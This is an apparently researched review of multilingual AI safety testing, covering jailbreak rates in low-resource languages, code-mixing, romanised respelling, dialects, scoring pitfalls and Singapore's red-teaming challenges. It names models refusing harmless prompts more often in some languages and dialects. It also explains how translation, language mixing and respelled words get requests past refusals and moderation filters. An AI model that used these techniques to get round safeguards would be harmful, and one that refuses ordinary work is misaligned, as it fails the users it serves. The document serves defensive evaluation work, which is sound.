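Yong and colleagues report a 79% attack success rate on GPT-4 in low-resource languages, while Deng and colleagues report 10%. Much of the difference comes from how they counted. When Deng and colleagues counted prompts that worked in any of their three low-resource languages, as Yong and colleagues did with theirs, the rate rose to 23%. The choice of languages probably explains much of the rest, since the two papers almost agree on Bengali, at 13.3% and 12.7% respectively. Yong and colleagues class Bengali as mid-resource,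 though, and Deng and colleagues class it as low-resource, so a developer who decides to "test low-resource languages" still has to choose which ones.

### Separating the language from the model and the prompt

An unsafe answer in Swahili could mean that the model is careless in every language, that the prompt is hard to refuse in any language, or that Swahili itself causes trouble. A plain success rate mixes these together. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the pupils are AI models, the questions are the MultiJail prompts, and a safe answer counts as correct. The method estimates four main quantities:

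- θ (theta) is a model's general tendency to answer safely.
- β (beta) is how hard a prompt is to answer safely in English.
- γ (gamma) is how much harder a language makes prompts in general.
- τ (tau) is how much harder a language makes one particular prompt, beyond the general effect.

For model j, prompt i and language L, the probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]).

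The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The term δ adjusts for a model that is unusually strong or weak in one language, and α measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. For English, γ, τ and δ are all zero.

In an invented example with α = 1 and δ = 0, a model with θ = 3 is given a prompt with β = 1. In English, the difference between θ and β is 2, and the model answers safely 88% of the time. If Swahili has γ = 0.5, the chance of a safe answer falls to 82%. If this prompt also has τ = 1.5 in Swahili, the chance falls to 50%. A large γ is a reason to test the whole language, while a large τ affects a single prompt that a tester might never try.

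In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues published tests of 61 configurations from five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. A configuration is a model with particular settings for how randomly it picks words. Each configuration answered all 3,150 prompts ten times, and GPT-5.2 judged the resulting answers, about 1.9 million in total. The models named in the results, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are mostly their makers' smaller and cheaper ones, so the findings may not hold for the largest models.

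Surprisingly, 22 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude ones. The Grok configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues ran most models at several settings, so the 22 probably represent only six or seven separate models. The GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the 2023 papers.

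Zhang and colleagues found that Grok failed to understand the Bengali prompts in only 2.2% of its answers, so harmless answers caused by incomprehension are too few to explain the gap. The reversal also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on a second set of prompts, XSafety, and the researchers don't know what causes it.

Zhang and colleagues also found that refusal works largely through one shared mechanism, so a model that refuses one kind of harmful request generally refuses the others. In a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that explain many answers, the main trait accounted for about seven times as much variation as the next. On XSafety the ratio was only 3.3, barely above the usual cut-off of 3. Factor analysis describes only how answers go together, so for evidence of what happens inside a model, they rely on separate research that traced refusal to a single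 direction in models' internal activity.

Testing a language with only one type of harm is not enough, because τ was highest for theft, property crime and weapons and lower for more abstract harms such as discrimination. A model could pass a short test made up of insults and still give advice on stealing cars in the same language.

Zhang and colleagues found that a prompt's language alone barely predicted whether the answer would be safe. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their full method scored 0.875 even on a language left out of the data, using only the model and the prompt. Language alone predicted so little partly because differences between model families cancel out, with Grok worse in English and GPT worse in Swahili. An average over many models is therefore a poor guide to which languages a particular developer should test.

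### How large the gap is in other recent tests

In tests of other models, the safety gap between languages ranges from none to large. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (November 2025) reported that GPT-4o answered 4% of plain harmful requests unsafely in English and between 3% and 8% in nine other languages. Its rate in Telugu was no higher than in English. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, tested with a jailbreak, gave unsafe answers 47.5% of the time in English, 23.5% in Spanish and 92% in Turkish.

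In September, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reported a small test of Llama-3.1-8B. None of the 75 English prompts got an unsafe answer, but 35 of the 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog did. In October, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested open models in up to 60 languages. Olmo's unsafe rate rose from 0% to 13.7% after translation, and Gemma and two Apertus models also became less safe on at least one set of prompts. But the Llama model it tested was most vulnerable in English, the opposite of the September result.

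The versions of Llama, the prompts and the judges may differ. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), also from October, found, like the September test, that Llama-3.1-8B is safer in English. The model refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5-7B refused unsafe prompts about equally often in all 12 languages, but it refused harmless prompts more often in the other languages (13% to 24%) than in English (6%). A test that counted only unsafe answers would miss these unnecessary refusals.

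| Test | Model | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues, October 2023 | GPT-4 | 1% | 16% to 53% in four low-resource languages |
| Deng and colleagues, October 2023 | GPT-4 | 1% | 6% on average in nine languages |
| *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, November 2025 | GPT-4o | 4% | 3% to 8% in nine languages |
| Zhang and colleagues, May 2026 | Grok, 16 configurations | 22% | 12% in Bengali |
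| *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, September 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 9% across five languages |
| *How I Aligned Your Model*, October 2026 | Olmo | 0% | 14% in up to 60 languages |

The prompts and judges differ from row to row, so only the comparison within each row means much.

### The test in 79 languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) is the widest comparison so far, covering English and 78 low-resource languages. Migone tested ten widely deployed models, not named in the abstract, and counted only prompts that a model had answered safely in English.

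Suppose a tester gives a model 100 harmful prompts in English, and it answers 80 safely. When the tester repeats all 100 in Hausa, the model gives unsafe answers to 24 of those 80 and to 16 of the other 20. The overall unsafe rate in Hausa is 40%, but translation didn't cause 16 of those 40 failures because they already occurred in English. The conditional bypass rate, which estimates how often translating a request gets past a safeguard that worked in English, is 24 out of 80, or 30%.

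Migone found high mean bypass rates, from 21.9% to 44.4%, but the measure counts only prompts that went from safe to unsafe. It excludes the four prompts in the Hausa example that went from unsafe to safe. A model could therefore be safer overall in Hausa than in English, as Grok was in Bengali, and still have a substantial bypass rate.

Chance can also raise the rate. Imagine a model that answers unsafely one time in five, at random, in every language. Of the prompts it answered safely in English, 20% would get unsafe answers in Hausa, even though the language made no difference. Asking each English prompt a second time would show how much of a bypass rate comes from chance. Chance matters more in low-resource languages, where Zhang and colleagues found that models' answers to the same prompt varied more.

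The models' ranking also depends on how the rates are calculated. Migone calculated them under three conditioning schemes that estimate the same quantity from the same answers, and nine of the ten models changed rank. An invented example shows how this can happen. Model A answers 90 prompts safely in English, and 27 of them fail after translation, a rate of 30%. Model B answers only 60 safely, and 15 fail, a rate of 25%, so B looks better. But A also answers B's 60 prompts safely in English, and only 12 of those fail after translation. On the prompts that both models answer safely in English, A's rate is therefore 20%, while B's is still 25%. A looked worse only because its rate also included 30 harder prompts that B had not answered safely in English.

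Bypasses were more common in some language families than in others, and this pattern was broadly similar across models. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) gives more detail about what appears to be an earlier version of the same study. Welo Data sells multilingual training data and testing, so it has an interest in finding a problem. The paper reports about 210,000 answers, with roughly 270 prompts per model in each language. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If 30% of answers in those Indo-European languages were unsafe, about 41% to 45% would be unsafe in the other two families. Word order, such as whether the verb comes before the object, made no meaningful difference.

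Welo Data's announcement in MultiLingual, *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer*, reports that the rate of unsafe answers about hate and discrimination was below 10% in English but between 40% and 50% in several low-resource languages.

### Bad translations and useless answers

Some of the measured gap between languages may come from the translations. Migone acknowledges that the languages with the most bypasses also tend to be those that machine translation handles badly, so the ordering of languages shared across models can't be attributed to safety alone. The differences between models remained under every control in the study, and bad translation can't easily explain them because all the models received the same text.

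Human translation can still leave errors in test prompts. Deng and colleagues had a second group of native speakers check samples of MultiJail and aimed for a pass rate above 97%. But when Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to rate all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts, they rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. One translation turned hot-wiring a car into warming it up. A judge who compares a model's answer with the original English could mark harmless instructions for warming up a car as unsafe.

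Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so most of the prompt-level gap has other causes. But bad translations were over-represented among the extreme cases. Some well-translated prompts were also outliers, and native speakers judged that 12 of 30 such outliers involved a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to American social security numbers. Zhang and colleagues treat these mismatches as a plausible but unproven factor because the sample is small.

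Judges can also mistake an incoherent or irrelevant answer for a harmful one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) scored the same 150 answers from Vicuna and two other models to low-resource attacks in three ways. The attacks' success rate was 96.0% with a keyword-based scorer, 62.7% with a model trained to judge answers, and 2.7% with a third scorer. Among the eight types of attack tested, the low-resource attacks ranked first on two of the scorers and last on the third. Of Vicuna's 50 answers, 31 just translated the request back into English, which was no use to an attacker but could pass for compliance because the answers contained no words of refusal.

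That finding doesn't overturn the 2023 result for GPT-4, because Yong and colleagues read the answers themselves and classed translations and nonsense as unclear. Unclear answers made up about two-thirds of those in Hmong and Guarani and none of those in English. They also noticed that harmful answers in low-resource languages were less detailed than those from an English jailbreak, so an answer that engaged with the request could still be of little practical use.

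A model can also look safer than it is because it understands a language poorly. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) put 400 prompts to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Much of the apparent safety in Yoruba was failure to engage with the request. *The Language Barrier* (2024) had already found that GPT-4 gave relevant answers to only about 80% of instructions in low-resource languages, compared with almost 100% in high-resource ones. Safety that comes from poor comprehension is likely to disappear when the next version of the model understands the language better.

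*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) shows that answers scored as "safe" can include both refusals and answers that mention trouble with the language. Ten models received harmful requests in English and fetched a web page to help answer them. Among the closed models' answers that a judge scored as safe, 49.1% were refusals when the page was in English. When the page was in another language, 43.2% were refusals and 9.0% mentioned trouble with the language. Testers who want to know whether safety training worked should count refusals separately from confused answers.

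### Which languages to pick

The simplest rule is to test the languages with the most users. This rule suits what Deng and colleagues call unintentional harm, where someone asks a question in their own language and gets a worse answer than an English speaker would. Suppose a chatbot receives a million sensitive requests a year in Indonesian and answers 1% of them unsafely, and receives 10,000 in Guarani and answers 40% of them unsafely. It gives 10,000 unsafe answers in Indonesian and 4,000 in Guarani, so Indonesian comes first even though the chatbot is much safer in it.

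Choosing languages by current usage can leave out those that chatbots handle badly. People tend to give up on a chatbot that works badly in their language, so low usage can be a result of neglect. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28% of the MultiJail prompts in Bengali, which had about 285 million native speakers at the time. Bengali would be near the top of any list ranked by number of speakers, but might not be if the list were ranked by current users.

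Attackers can pick any language, so for deliberate misuse, the language in which a model's safeguards are weakest matters more than the one with the most users. Someone who speaks only English can use a translation service to send a request in Zulu and translate the answer back. In 2023, Google's service already covered 77 low-resource languages and charged two cents for 1,000 characters.

That is a reason to choose languages by measured weakness. This method directs testers to languages where failures are known to exist, and it can turn up ones that a developer would not have suspected, such as Turkish for Llama or English for Grok. But somebody has to measure the weakness first. A cheap automated survey can do that, but it will count bad translations as safety failures and a model's failure to understand a prompt as safe behavior. Its results also apply only to the model tested, so a developer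 can't use another company's list of weak languages.

A developer that can test only six languages should learn more by choosing one from each of six language families than by choosing six close relatives, and Migone's results suggest that the families do differ. But family is a crude category. Scots Gaelic, Bengali and Italian are all Indo-European, yet GPT-4's rates in 2023 were 43%, 13% and 0.6%, so a developer could not have predicted the Scots Gaelic result from the Italian one. Welo Data itself suggests that the differences follow the amount of data available in each language. If so, family is partly a proxy for the amount of data, which a developer could check directly.

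The more severe a harm is, the more languages are worth testing for it. A developer can accept some failures in rarely used languages when the harm is a mild stereotype. When the harm is help with a biological weapon, one failure in any language could be enough, so the Frontier Model Forum advises testing for jailbreaks in more languages. But the answer has to be good enough to help somebody. The Forum wants such tests to measure whether the model gives people abilities they would otherwise lack, which requires testers who know both the language and the science. Few people know both Guarani and virology, so a developer will have to rely on automated tests for most languages and reserve the experts for those in which the model gives competent answers.

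The Forum suggests tiers, with full testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for more, and a minimum standard for low-resource ones. The evidence above supports a similar approach with a few additions. Every test should include English, both as a baseline and because some models do worst in it. The automated survey should cover every language in which the model can hold a conversation, ask each prompt several times, and include physical crimes as well as insults. Someone who reads the language should check a sample of the answers before the developer relies on the score. A developer that can pay for human testers in ten languages might choose the five most used, the three weakest from different families, and two where it has specific reasons to fear severe misuse. The exact split is a matter of judgement, but using only one of these rules would leave a predictable gap in coverage.

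The list of languages to test will also go out of date. Dan and colleagues describe research in which teaching a model a new low-resource language weakened its refusals, even though the training data contained nothing harmful. So adding a language to a product is a reason to retest the languages already covered.

A language can be on the list and still be tested poorly. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited 21 resources for Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that claims of broad coverage often did not hold up for individual languages. Developers should therefore publish who wrote the prompts and who judged the answers, along with the number of attempts in each language.

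## Testing dialects, mixed languages and informal speech

A developer that tests Arabic, Hindi and Bengali can still miss much of what speakers of those languages type. More than half of the world's people speak at least two languages, and they often mix them online, according to *COMI-LINGUA* (2025), which presents a dataset of Hindi mixed with English, or Hinglish. People write Hinglish in both the Roman alphabet and Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. *SalamahBench* (2026) explains that Arabic speakers use the standard language mainly in formal settings and a regional variety, such as Egyptian or Moroccan, for most everyday communication. Translation programs normally produce standard Arabic, so a test set built with one leaves out the varieties people use most.

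Because of this gap, testers can miss attacks in which a model helps with a harmful request that it would refuse in standard language. They can also miss harmless requests that the model wrongly blocks, and cases where people get worse answers because of how they write. Most experiments so far have looked only for harmful requests that get through.

### Several languages in one request

Code-mixing, or code-switching, is the use of two or more languages in one sentence or conversation. *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024) used GPT-4o to combine the ten language versions of each of the 315 MultiJail prompts into a single query. The average query contained about eight languages. GPT-4o also judged the answers.

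| Unsafe answers | English | Javanese | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4% | 19.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 21.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16.3% | 28.6% | 33.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 20.5% | 41.1% | 46.7% |
| Mistral (7B) | 18.1% | 37.2% | 43.2% |

Mixing languages raised the rate to about double the English rate or more. (The paper's abstract puts the increase at 46.7%, which doesn't match these figures.) But mixing added only 5 to 11 points to the rate for Javanese alone, except with Claude, which did worse in Javanese than in the mixture. Much of the effect may therefore come from the low-resource languages in the mix.

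The English baseline also looks too high. The judge labelled 99.2% of GPT-4o's English answers as refusals and 13.7% as successful attacks, so at least 12.8% got both labels. An overlap that large suggests the judge too readily labelled attacks successful, although a model can refuse and then help anyway.

Yoo and colleagues also tested prompts that mix two languages, which is common in daily life, whereas hardly anyone mixes eight. These prompts succeeded more often than single-language prompts but less often than prompts mixing ten languages.

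Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, tested prompts closer to ordinary usage. They used a program to insert English into sentences in ten other languages, keeping about 60% of each sentence in the main language. On 814 prompts about widely recognised harms, mixing languages raised the rate of unsafe answers from 9% to 68% for phi-4B, from 28% to 49% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 18% to 72% for Mistral 7B.

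They also wrote 300 prompts about local sensitivities, such as caste discrimination. Even without mixing, the three models answered 37%, 75% and 74% of these unsafely. For Llama and Mistral, moving to a local subject therefore raised the rate at least as much as mixing did. A tester who can write Hinglish but doesn't know which subjects are sensitive in India would have found only some of the unsafe answers.

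### Romanised and respelled text

Many young Arabic speakers text in Arabizi, which writes Arabic in Latin letters, with digits for sounds that English lacks. Some do so because Arabic script is hard to type on their keyboards or because they struggle with Arabic spelling. In *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*, Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2024) translated the 520 AdvBench prompts into Arabic by machine, proofread them, and converted them letter by letter into Latin script. They then read the models' answers themselves.

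GPT-4 answered 2.5% of the prompts unsafely in standard Arabic, 3.5% in Arabizi with digits, 10.2% in Arabizi without digits, and 12.1% in a formal transliteration with accented letters. Testing only in standard Arabic would miss these attacks, but mainly learners of Arabic use the most successful form. Arabizi with digits is the closest to real texting, and it produced only slightly more unsafe answers than standard Arabic. GPT-4 misunderstood 61% of the prompts in this form, which may be partly because of how they were converted. Arabic script usually leaves out short vowels, so the letter-by-letter method turned the word for "pen" into "8lm", where a person would probably have typed some vowels.

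The evidence for romanised Hindi is stronger. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, prepared three versions of 460 harmful prompts: English, Hinglish in Roman letters, and Hinglish with the sensitive words respelled by sound, as people often do in text messages. They respelled the words by hand. GPT-4o mini's rate of harmful answers rose from 10% to 24% to 50% across the three versions, and Llama 3 8B's from 6% to 34% to 63%. Respelling did not increase the failures of the other two models, Gemma and Mistral, which already failed on most of the ordinary Hinglish prompts. When GPT-4o mini didn't refuse a respelled prompt, its answer was relevant 99% of the time, so the respelling had clearly not obscured the request.

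Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicJR*, seem to have found the opposite. When they romanised prompts in 12 South Asian languages with a program, the average jailbreak success rate across 12 models fell from 75.5% to 41.6%. However, the tasks were harmless. The researchers wrapped them in pressuring instructions, then counted agreement to do the task as a jailbreak and malformed answers as abstentions. The lower rate could therefore mean that models resisted manipulation better, but it could also mean that they wrongly refused more harmless work or lost track of the required format, both of which would be failures for someone who writes Urdu in Roman letters.

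### Dialects and levels of formality

Singlish is an everyday variety of English in Singapore that borrows from the country's other languages. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) used the SGToxicGuard dataset to test Singlish alongside English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The dataset's hateful statements came from an earlier test set, SGHateCheck, whose makers used language models to translate and paraphrase sentences, then had native speakers refine them.

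Six models each replied to a hateful remark, filled a blank in a hateful sentence with a social group (or declined to choose one), and rewrote a hateful statement as an engaging tweet.

| GPT-4o mini, no examples given | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful reply in conversation | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Chose a group to fill the blank | 3.0% | 8.8% | 40.5% | 8.3% | 72.8% |
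| Wrote a hateful tweet | 1.5% | 32.2% | 15.0% | 15.6% | 45.0% |

A developer that tested GPT-4o mini only in conversation would have concluded that it was safe in Singlish. SeaLLM, which is tuned for Southeast Asian languages, did no better. It wrote hateful tweets 60% of the time in Singlish and 9% of the time in English. These are missed attacks, but how often they succeed depends heavily on the set-up. When Hu and colleagues first showed the models two example hateful tweets, GPT-4o mini's Singlish rate fell to 0.4%, while the rates for Llama, Mistral, Qwen and SeaLLM rose. GPT-4o mini also judged all the replies and tweets, including its own.

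Formal prompts can draw more unsafe answers than informal ones. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) compared registers, or levels of formality, within Bengali. A native speaker wrote 309 of the 879 prompts, and Claude Opus 4.7 generated the other 570, which native speakers then reviewed. Across 18 models, 63.3% of answers were at least partly unsafe when the prompt was in formal newspaper Bengali, compared with 50.4% for English and 45.8% for casual Bengali mixed with English.

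Formality is only one possible explanation, because the formal prompts asked for a newspaper investigation while the casual ones asked a peer for help. Most of the extra failures were partial, such as a mock news article that named criminals' tactics without giving full instructions. When only fully harmful answers are counted, English had the highest rate of the three at 18.7%, followed by formal Bengali at 13.5% and casual Bengali at 7.7%. Still, a team of young Bangladeshis who wrote prompts only the way they text could have missed the failures that the newspaper framing produced.

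In other tests, models rarely gave unsafe answers to prompts in dialect. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) tested seven models on 500 harmful prompts in dialectal Arabic, and their rates of unsafe answers ranged from 0.2% to 4.6%. The automated judge's ratings differed from a human's on 22% of sampled answers, so the ranking of the models is unreliable, but the results don't suggest a widespread failure.

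### How models treat the speaker

Research on African American English, a variety that many Black Americans speak, focuses more on unequal treatment than on attacks. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models to complete about 2,200 harmless sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. They changed only the instruction before each opening, writing it in standard English, African American English or Singlish. In other versions, the user stated his race or nationality in standard English. Haq and Saldías used a language model rather than native speakers to write the dialect versions, then checked them against linguistic descriptions.

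Of the two models, Qwen never refused, while Gemma evaded the task 116 times in African American English, 95 times in standard English and 16 times in Singlish. When the user said he was a Black man, Gemma evaded the task 630 times, often with a request for the "full prompt".

Haq and Saldías call the lower number of evasions for dialect a "dialect jailbreak", but they are mostly comparing dialect users with users who stated their race. African American English led to slightly more evasions than standard English, and since the requests were harmless, every evasion was a failure to help. They also used only one instruction per dialect, so the low figure for Singlish could come from how that instruction was worded.

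A model can treat speakers of different dialects unequally even when it answers all their questions. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that models explained their answers in simpler language when the question was in African American English. Some users might welcome simpler explanations and others might find them condescending, but a test that scores answers only as safe or unsafe would miss this difference in language.

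### Why unusual text might get past safeguards

A language model reads text in chunks called tokens. A common word is often a single token, while an unusual spelling breaks into several. Aswal and Jaiswal argue that respelling splits a dangerous word into harmless-looking pieces, so the model can still work out the meaning from context, but its safety training, which used standard spellings, doesn't take effect. As evidence, they trained a model so that, from a certain layer onwards, it processed respelled prompts the same way as the English ones. It began refusing again, although they had not retrained it to refuse.

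Banerjee and colleagues measured how strongly each word influenced a model's answer. In one example, an English word for destruction scored 0.92 out of 1, while its Hindi equivalent in a mixed sentence scored 0.33. This fits the explanation that breaking up words makes harm harder for a model to recognise, though the score could be a result of the harmful answer as much as a cause. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found only modest correlations, of about 0.3, between tokenisation and jailbreak success, and in their test romanised text made compliance less likely. Breaking up words can probably also weaken a model's grasp of the task, and which effect is stronger may differ between models.

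Sparse training data is another possible cause. Islam and colleagues searched 80,587 prompts from 12 open English safety datasets for 20 terms tied to harms in Bangladesh. The only match was "dowry". "Methamphetamine" appeared 290 times, but *yaba*, the local name for pills that contain it, never did. Developers of closed models may have better data. The missing terms also can't explain why formal Bengali did worse than casual Bengali, since prompts in both registers used them. Haq and Saldías cite research that found African American English in as little as 0.007% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because automated quality and toxicity filters remove it.

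Filters tuned to standard spelling can miss harmful text and can also flag harmless text. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged about 61% of Aswal and Jaiswal's English prompts but only 7% of the respelled Hinglish ones. Haq and Saldías cite research which found that harmful-content detectors flag African American English disproportionately. Blocking statistically unusual text wouldn't help, because harmless respelled prompts were just as unusual as harmful ones in Aswal and Jaiswal's test. Dan and colleagues describe filters that read individual characters or bytes instead of tokens, which should make them less sensitive to spelling.

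### Would anybody write like this?

Many of these inputs may be artificial, and the failures may come from clever prompting rather than the language variety. The best evidence for this is in *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026), which tested 50 harmful prompts on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner in Shanghainese, Cantonese and classical Chinese. Plain translations into these varieties succeeded 0% to 8% of the time, about as often as English or Mandarin. When a program searched for persuasive framings, success rose to between 98% and 100%, both in these varieties and in standard Mandarin.

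A language model wrote Xu's dialect prompts, so they may not be what a person from Shanghai would type. Dialect also can't improve an attack that already succeeds every time. Still, the result suggests that a developer worried about deliberate attacks on these models would learn more from testing new framings in Mandarin than from translating old prompts into Shanghainese.

Recruiting speakers of a dialect or mixed language is useful mainly because ordinary users write in ways that programs imitate badly. Samples of toxic Singlish in *Safe at the Margins* (2025) combine several languages, abbreviations and loose spellings within a sentence. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) acknowledges that its program-made Hinglish lacks the irregular switches between languages, borrowed filler words, varied spellings and personal styles of real Hinglish. Artificial text still matters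 for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can use a program to produce it. But a developer can test for it with the same kind of program, so it is a poor reason to recruit speakers.

There is some evidence that human writers change the results. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), jailbreak rates were higher with human translation than with machine translation, by a relative 12% in isiXhosa and 313% in isiZulu. When Yoo and colleagues built their mixtures from machine translations, GPT-3.5's rate of unsafe answers was 22.7%, compared with 29.5% for human translations, which they suspected contained more slang. Neither experiment tested a dialect, though, and nobody seems to have done a large-scale comparison of the same dialect prompts written by programs and by native speakers.

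### Adding varieties to a test plan

The people who write the prompts should use that variety of the language in daily life, and one writer per language is rarely enough. Testing Bengali well might take both a student who texts in a mixture of Bengali and English and a journalist who writes formal reports in Bengali. Each should write some requests from scratch, because a translated list covers only the harms chosen for the English one.

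Dan and colleagues distinguish prompts by their mix of languages, their script, their use of translation, and whether the harm is universal or local. A tester can change one of these at a time. For example, they could write the same request in Hindi in Devanagari, in Hindi in Roman letters, and in Hinglish in Roman letters. If the framing also changes, the result will be as hard to interpret as the Bengali one.

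To check that prompts are natural, an organiser could mix them with real messages, shared with permission, and ask other speakers which ones look odd. "Would someone you know send this?" is probably a better question than "Is this authentic?", because reviewers can disagree about what counts as authentic. Two native speakers who reviewed 143 of Islam and colleagues' generated prompts agreed on the register 94% of the time but on cultural authenticity only 52% of the time, largely because they differed over whether English words belonged in authentic Bengali. Reviewers should also leave irregular spellings alone, because they are part of what is being tested.

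Each harmful prompt in a variety needs other prompts beside it:

| Control prompt | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| The same harmful request in the standard language | Whether the variety made the model less safe |
| A similar but harmless request in the variety | Whether the model blocks ordinary users |
| The same harmless request in the standard language | Whether it blocks those users more than others, or gives them worse answers |
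| A request to restate the prompt in standard language | Whether a "safe" answer was only a misunderstanding |

Two recent datasets cover parts of this design. *AfriGuard* (2026) pairs safe and unsafe prompts in ten African languages and English, using scenarios specific to each country. *SalamahBench* has 49,620 harmful prompts that express the same intents in standard Arabic and five regional varieties. It defines "Dialect Shift" as the change in a model's average attack success rate between the standard language and a dialect.

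Suppose a model's attack success rate is 8% in standard Arabic and 3% in Moroccan Arabic, a shift of minus 5 points. If the model also refuses 4% of harmless requests in standard Arabic and 20% in Moroccan Arabic, it may simply be refusing more requests of every kind in Moroccan Arabic rather than recognizing harmful ones better. Islam and colleagues didn't test any harmless prompts, so they couldn't tell whether training a model to refuse their newspaper-style requests would also stop it from helping Bangladeshi journalists.

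## Running a regional exercise: the Singapore challenges of 2024 and 2026

A regional exercise brings together testers from several countries, who write their own requests and may also choose which harms to look for. Most of the tests in the last two sections instead began with a fixed list of harmful requests and changed the language, script or tone. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, has run two regional exercises. In 2024, testers from nine countries looked for cultural stereotypes in four language models. In 2026, testers from 14 countries tried to get secrets out of simulated apps.

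Local experts helped to choose the harms in 2024, but people could disagree about whether a model had failed. The 2026 exercise avoided that disagreement because a tester either obtained the secret or didn't, but the organisers had chosen every harm in advance.

### The 2024 exercise

IMDA worked with Humane Intelligence, a US nonprofit that organises public tests of AI systems. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) divides the work into four stages. The organisers defined the risks with local experts, then designed the challenge, including its rules and scoring. After testers submitted the failures they found, annotators decided which ones counted, and the organisers analysed the results.

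IMDA found the 54 experts through a partner institute in each country, and they came from fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. Two members of the Japanese team write in the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* that each country sent five red-teamers and one annotator. So only 45 of the 54 attacked the models, which fits IMDA's figure of about 30 accepted failures per person.

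The red-teamers had two hours to test in English and two more in a regional language. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya 23 and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. Each country's red-teamers tested three of the four models, which were given codenames. In December, another 308 people from seven of the countries took part online over 12 days.

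### How local workshops changed the list of harms

Two weeks before the event, the organisers held two online workshops. They offered nine categories of bias, drawing on BBQ, an American test set about social stereotypes. They asked each red-teamer for at least ten examples, in English and in their own language. Each country then voted for the categories of most concern.

| Country | Top three concerns, in order |
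|---|---|
| China | National identity, geography, gender |
| India | Caste, religion, gender |
| Indonesia | Socio-economic status, geography, religion |
| Japan | Gender, socio-economic status, race or ethnicity |
| Malaysia | Race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
| Singapore | Race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
| South Korea | Gender, geography, physical appearance |
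| Thailand | National identity, socio-economic status, geography |
| Vietnam | Geography, gender, age |

The Indian participants put caste first, although it was not among the nine categories. Age was one of the categories, and the Vietnamese participants described a bias that favours older people, who are seen as wiser, over younger ones. A tester who knew just the category's name might have looked only for insults to older people.

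The South Koreans added physical appearance because their country has strong expectations about height, skin and glasses. IMDA calls this unique to South Korea, but it is one of the nine categories in the BBQ benchmark. The organisers had left it off their own list, so the South Koreans corrected an omission rather than finding a harm new to researchers.

The participants' examples were probably more useful than their votes, because a developer could have a complete list of categories and still not know what the examples explained. Thai participants explained that "wat kids" (temple kids) are poor and "connection kids" have money and influence. Chinese participants described the expression "hit the porcelain", which originally referred to elderly people who fake an injury to get compensation.

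One failure from the main event shows how this knowledge helps. The Singaporean participants had listed the stereotype that Indians drink too much. A tester later asked a model to write a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use, and to choose suitable names. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. The men talk about their regrets, and a reader who did not recognise the names would see nothing wrong.

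However, a small panel that votes for its three main worries will tend to leave out harms to small groups. No country put disability or sexual orientation in its top three, so neither became a challenge of its own, even though Indonesian participants had described widespread prejudice against gay people. The final list had gender, geography and national identity, race and religion, socio-economic status, and an open category for anything else, which testers could still use for disability.

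### Writing as an ordinary user

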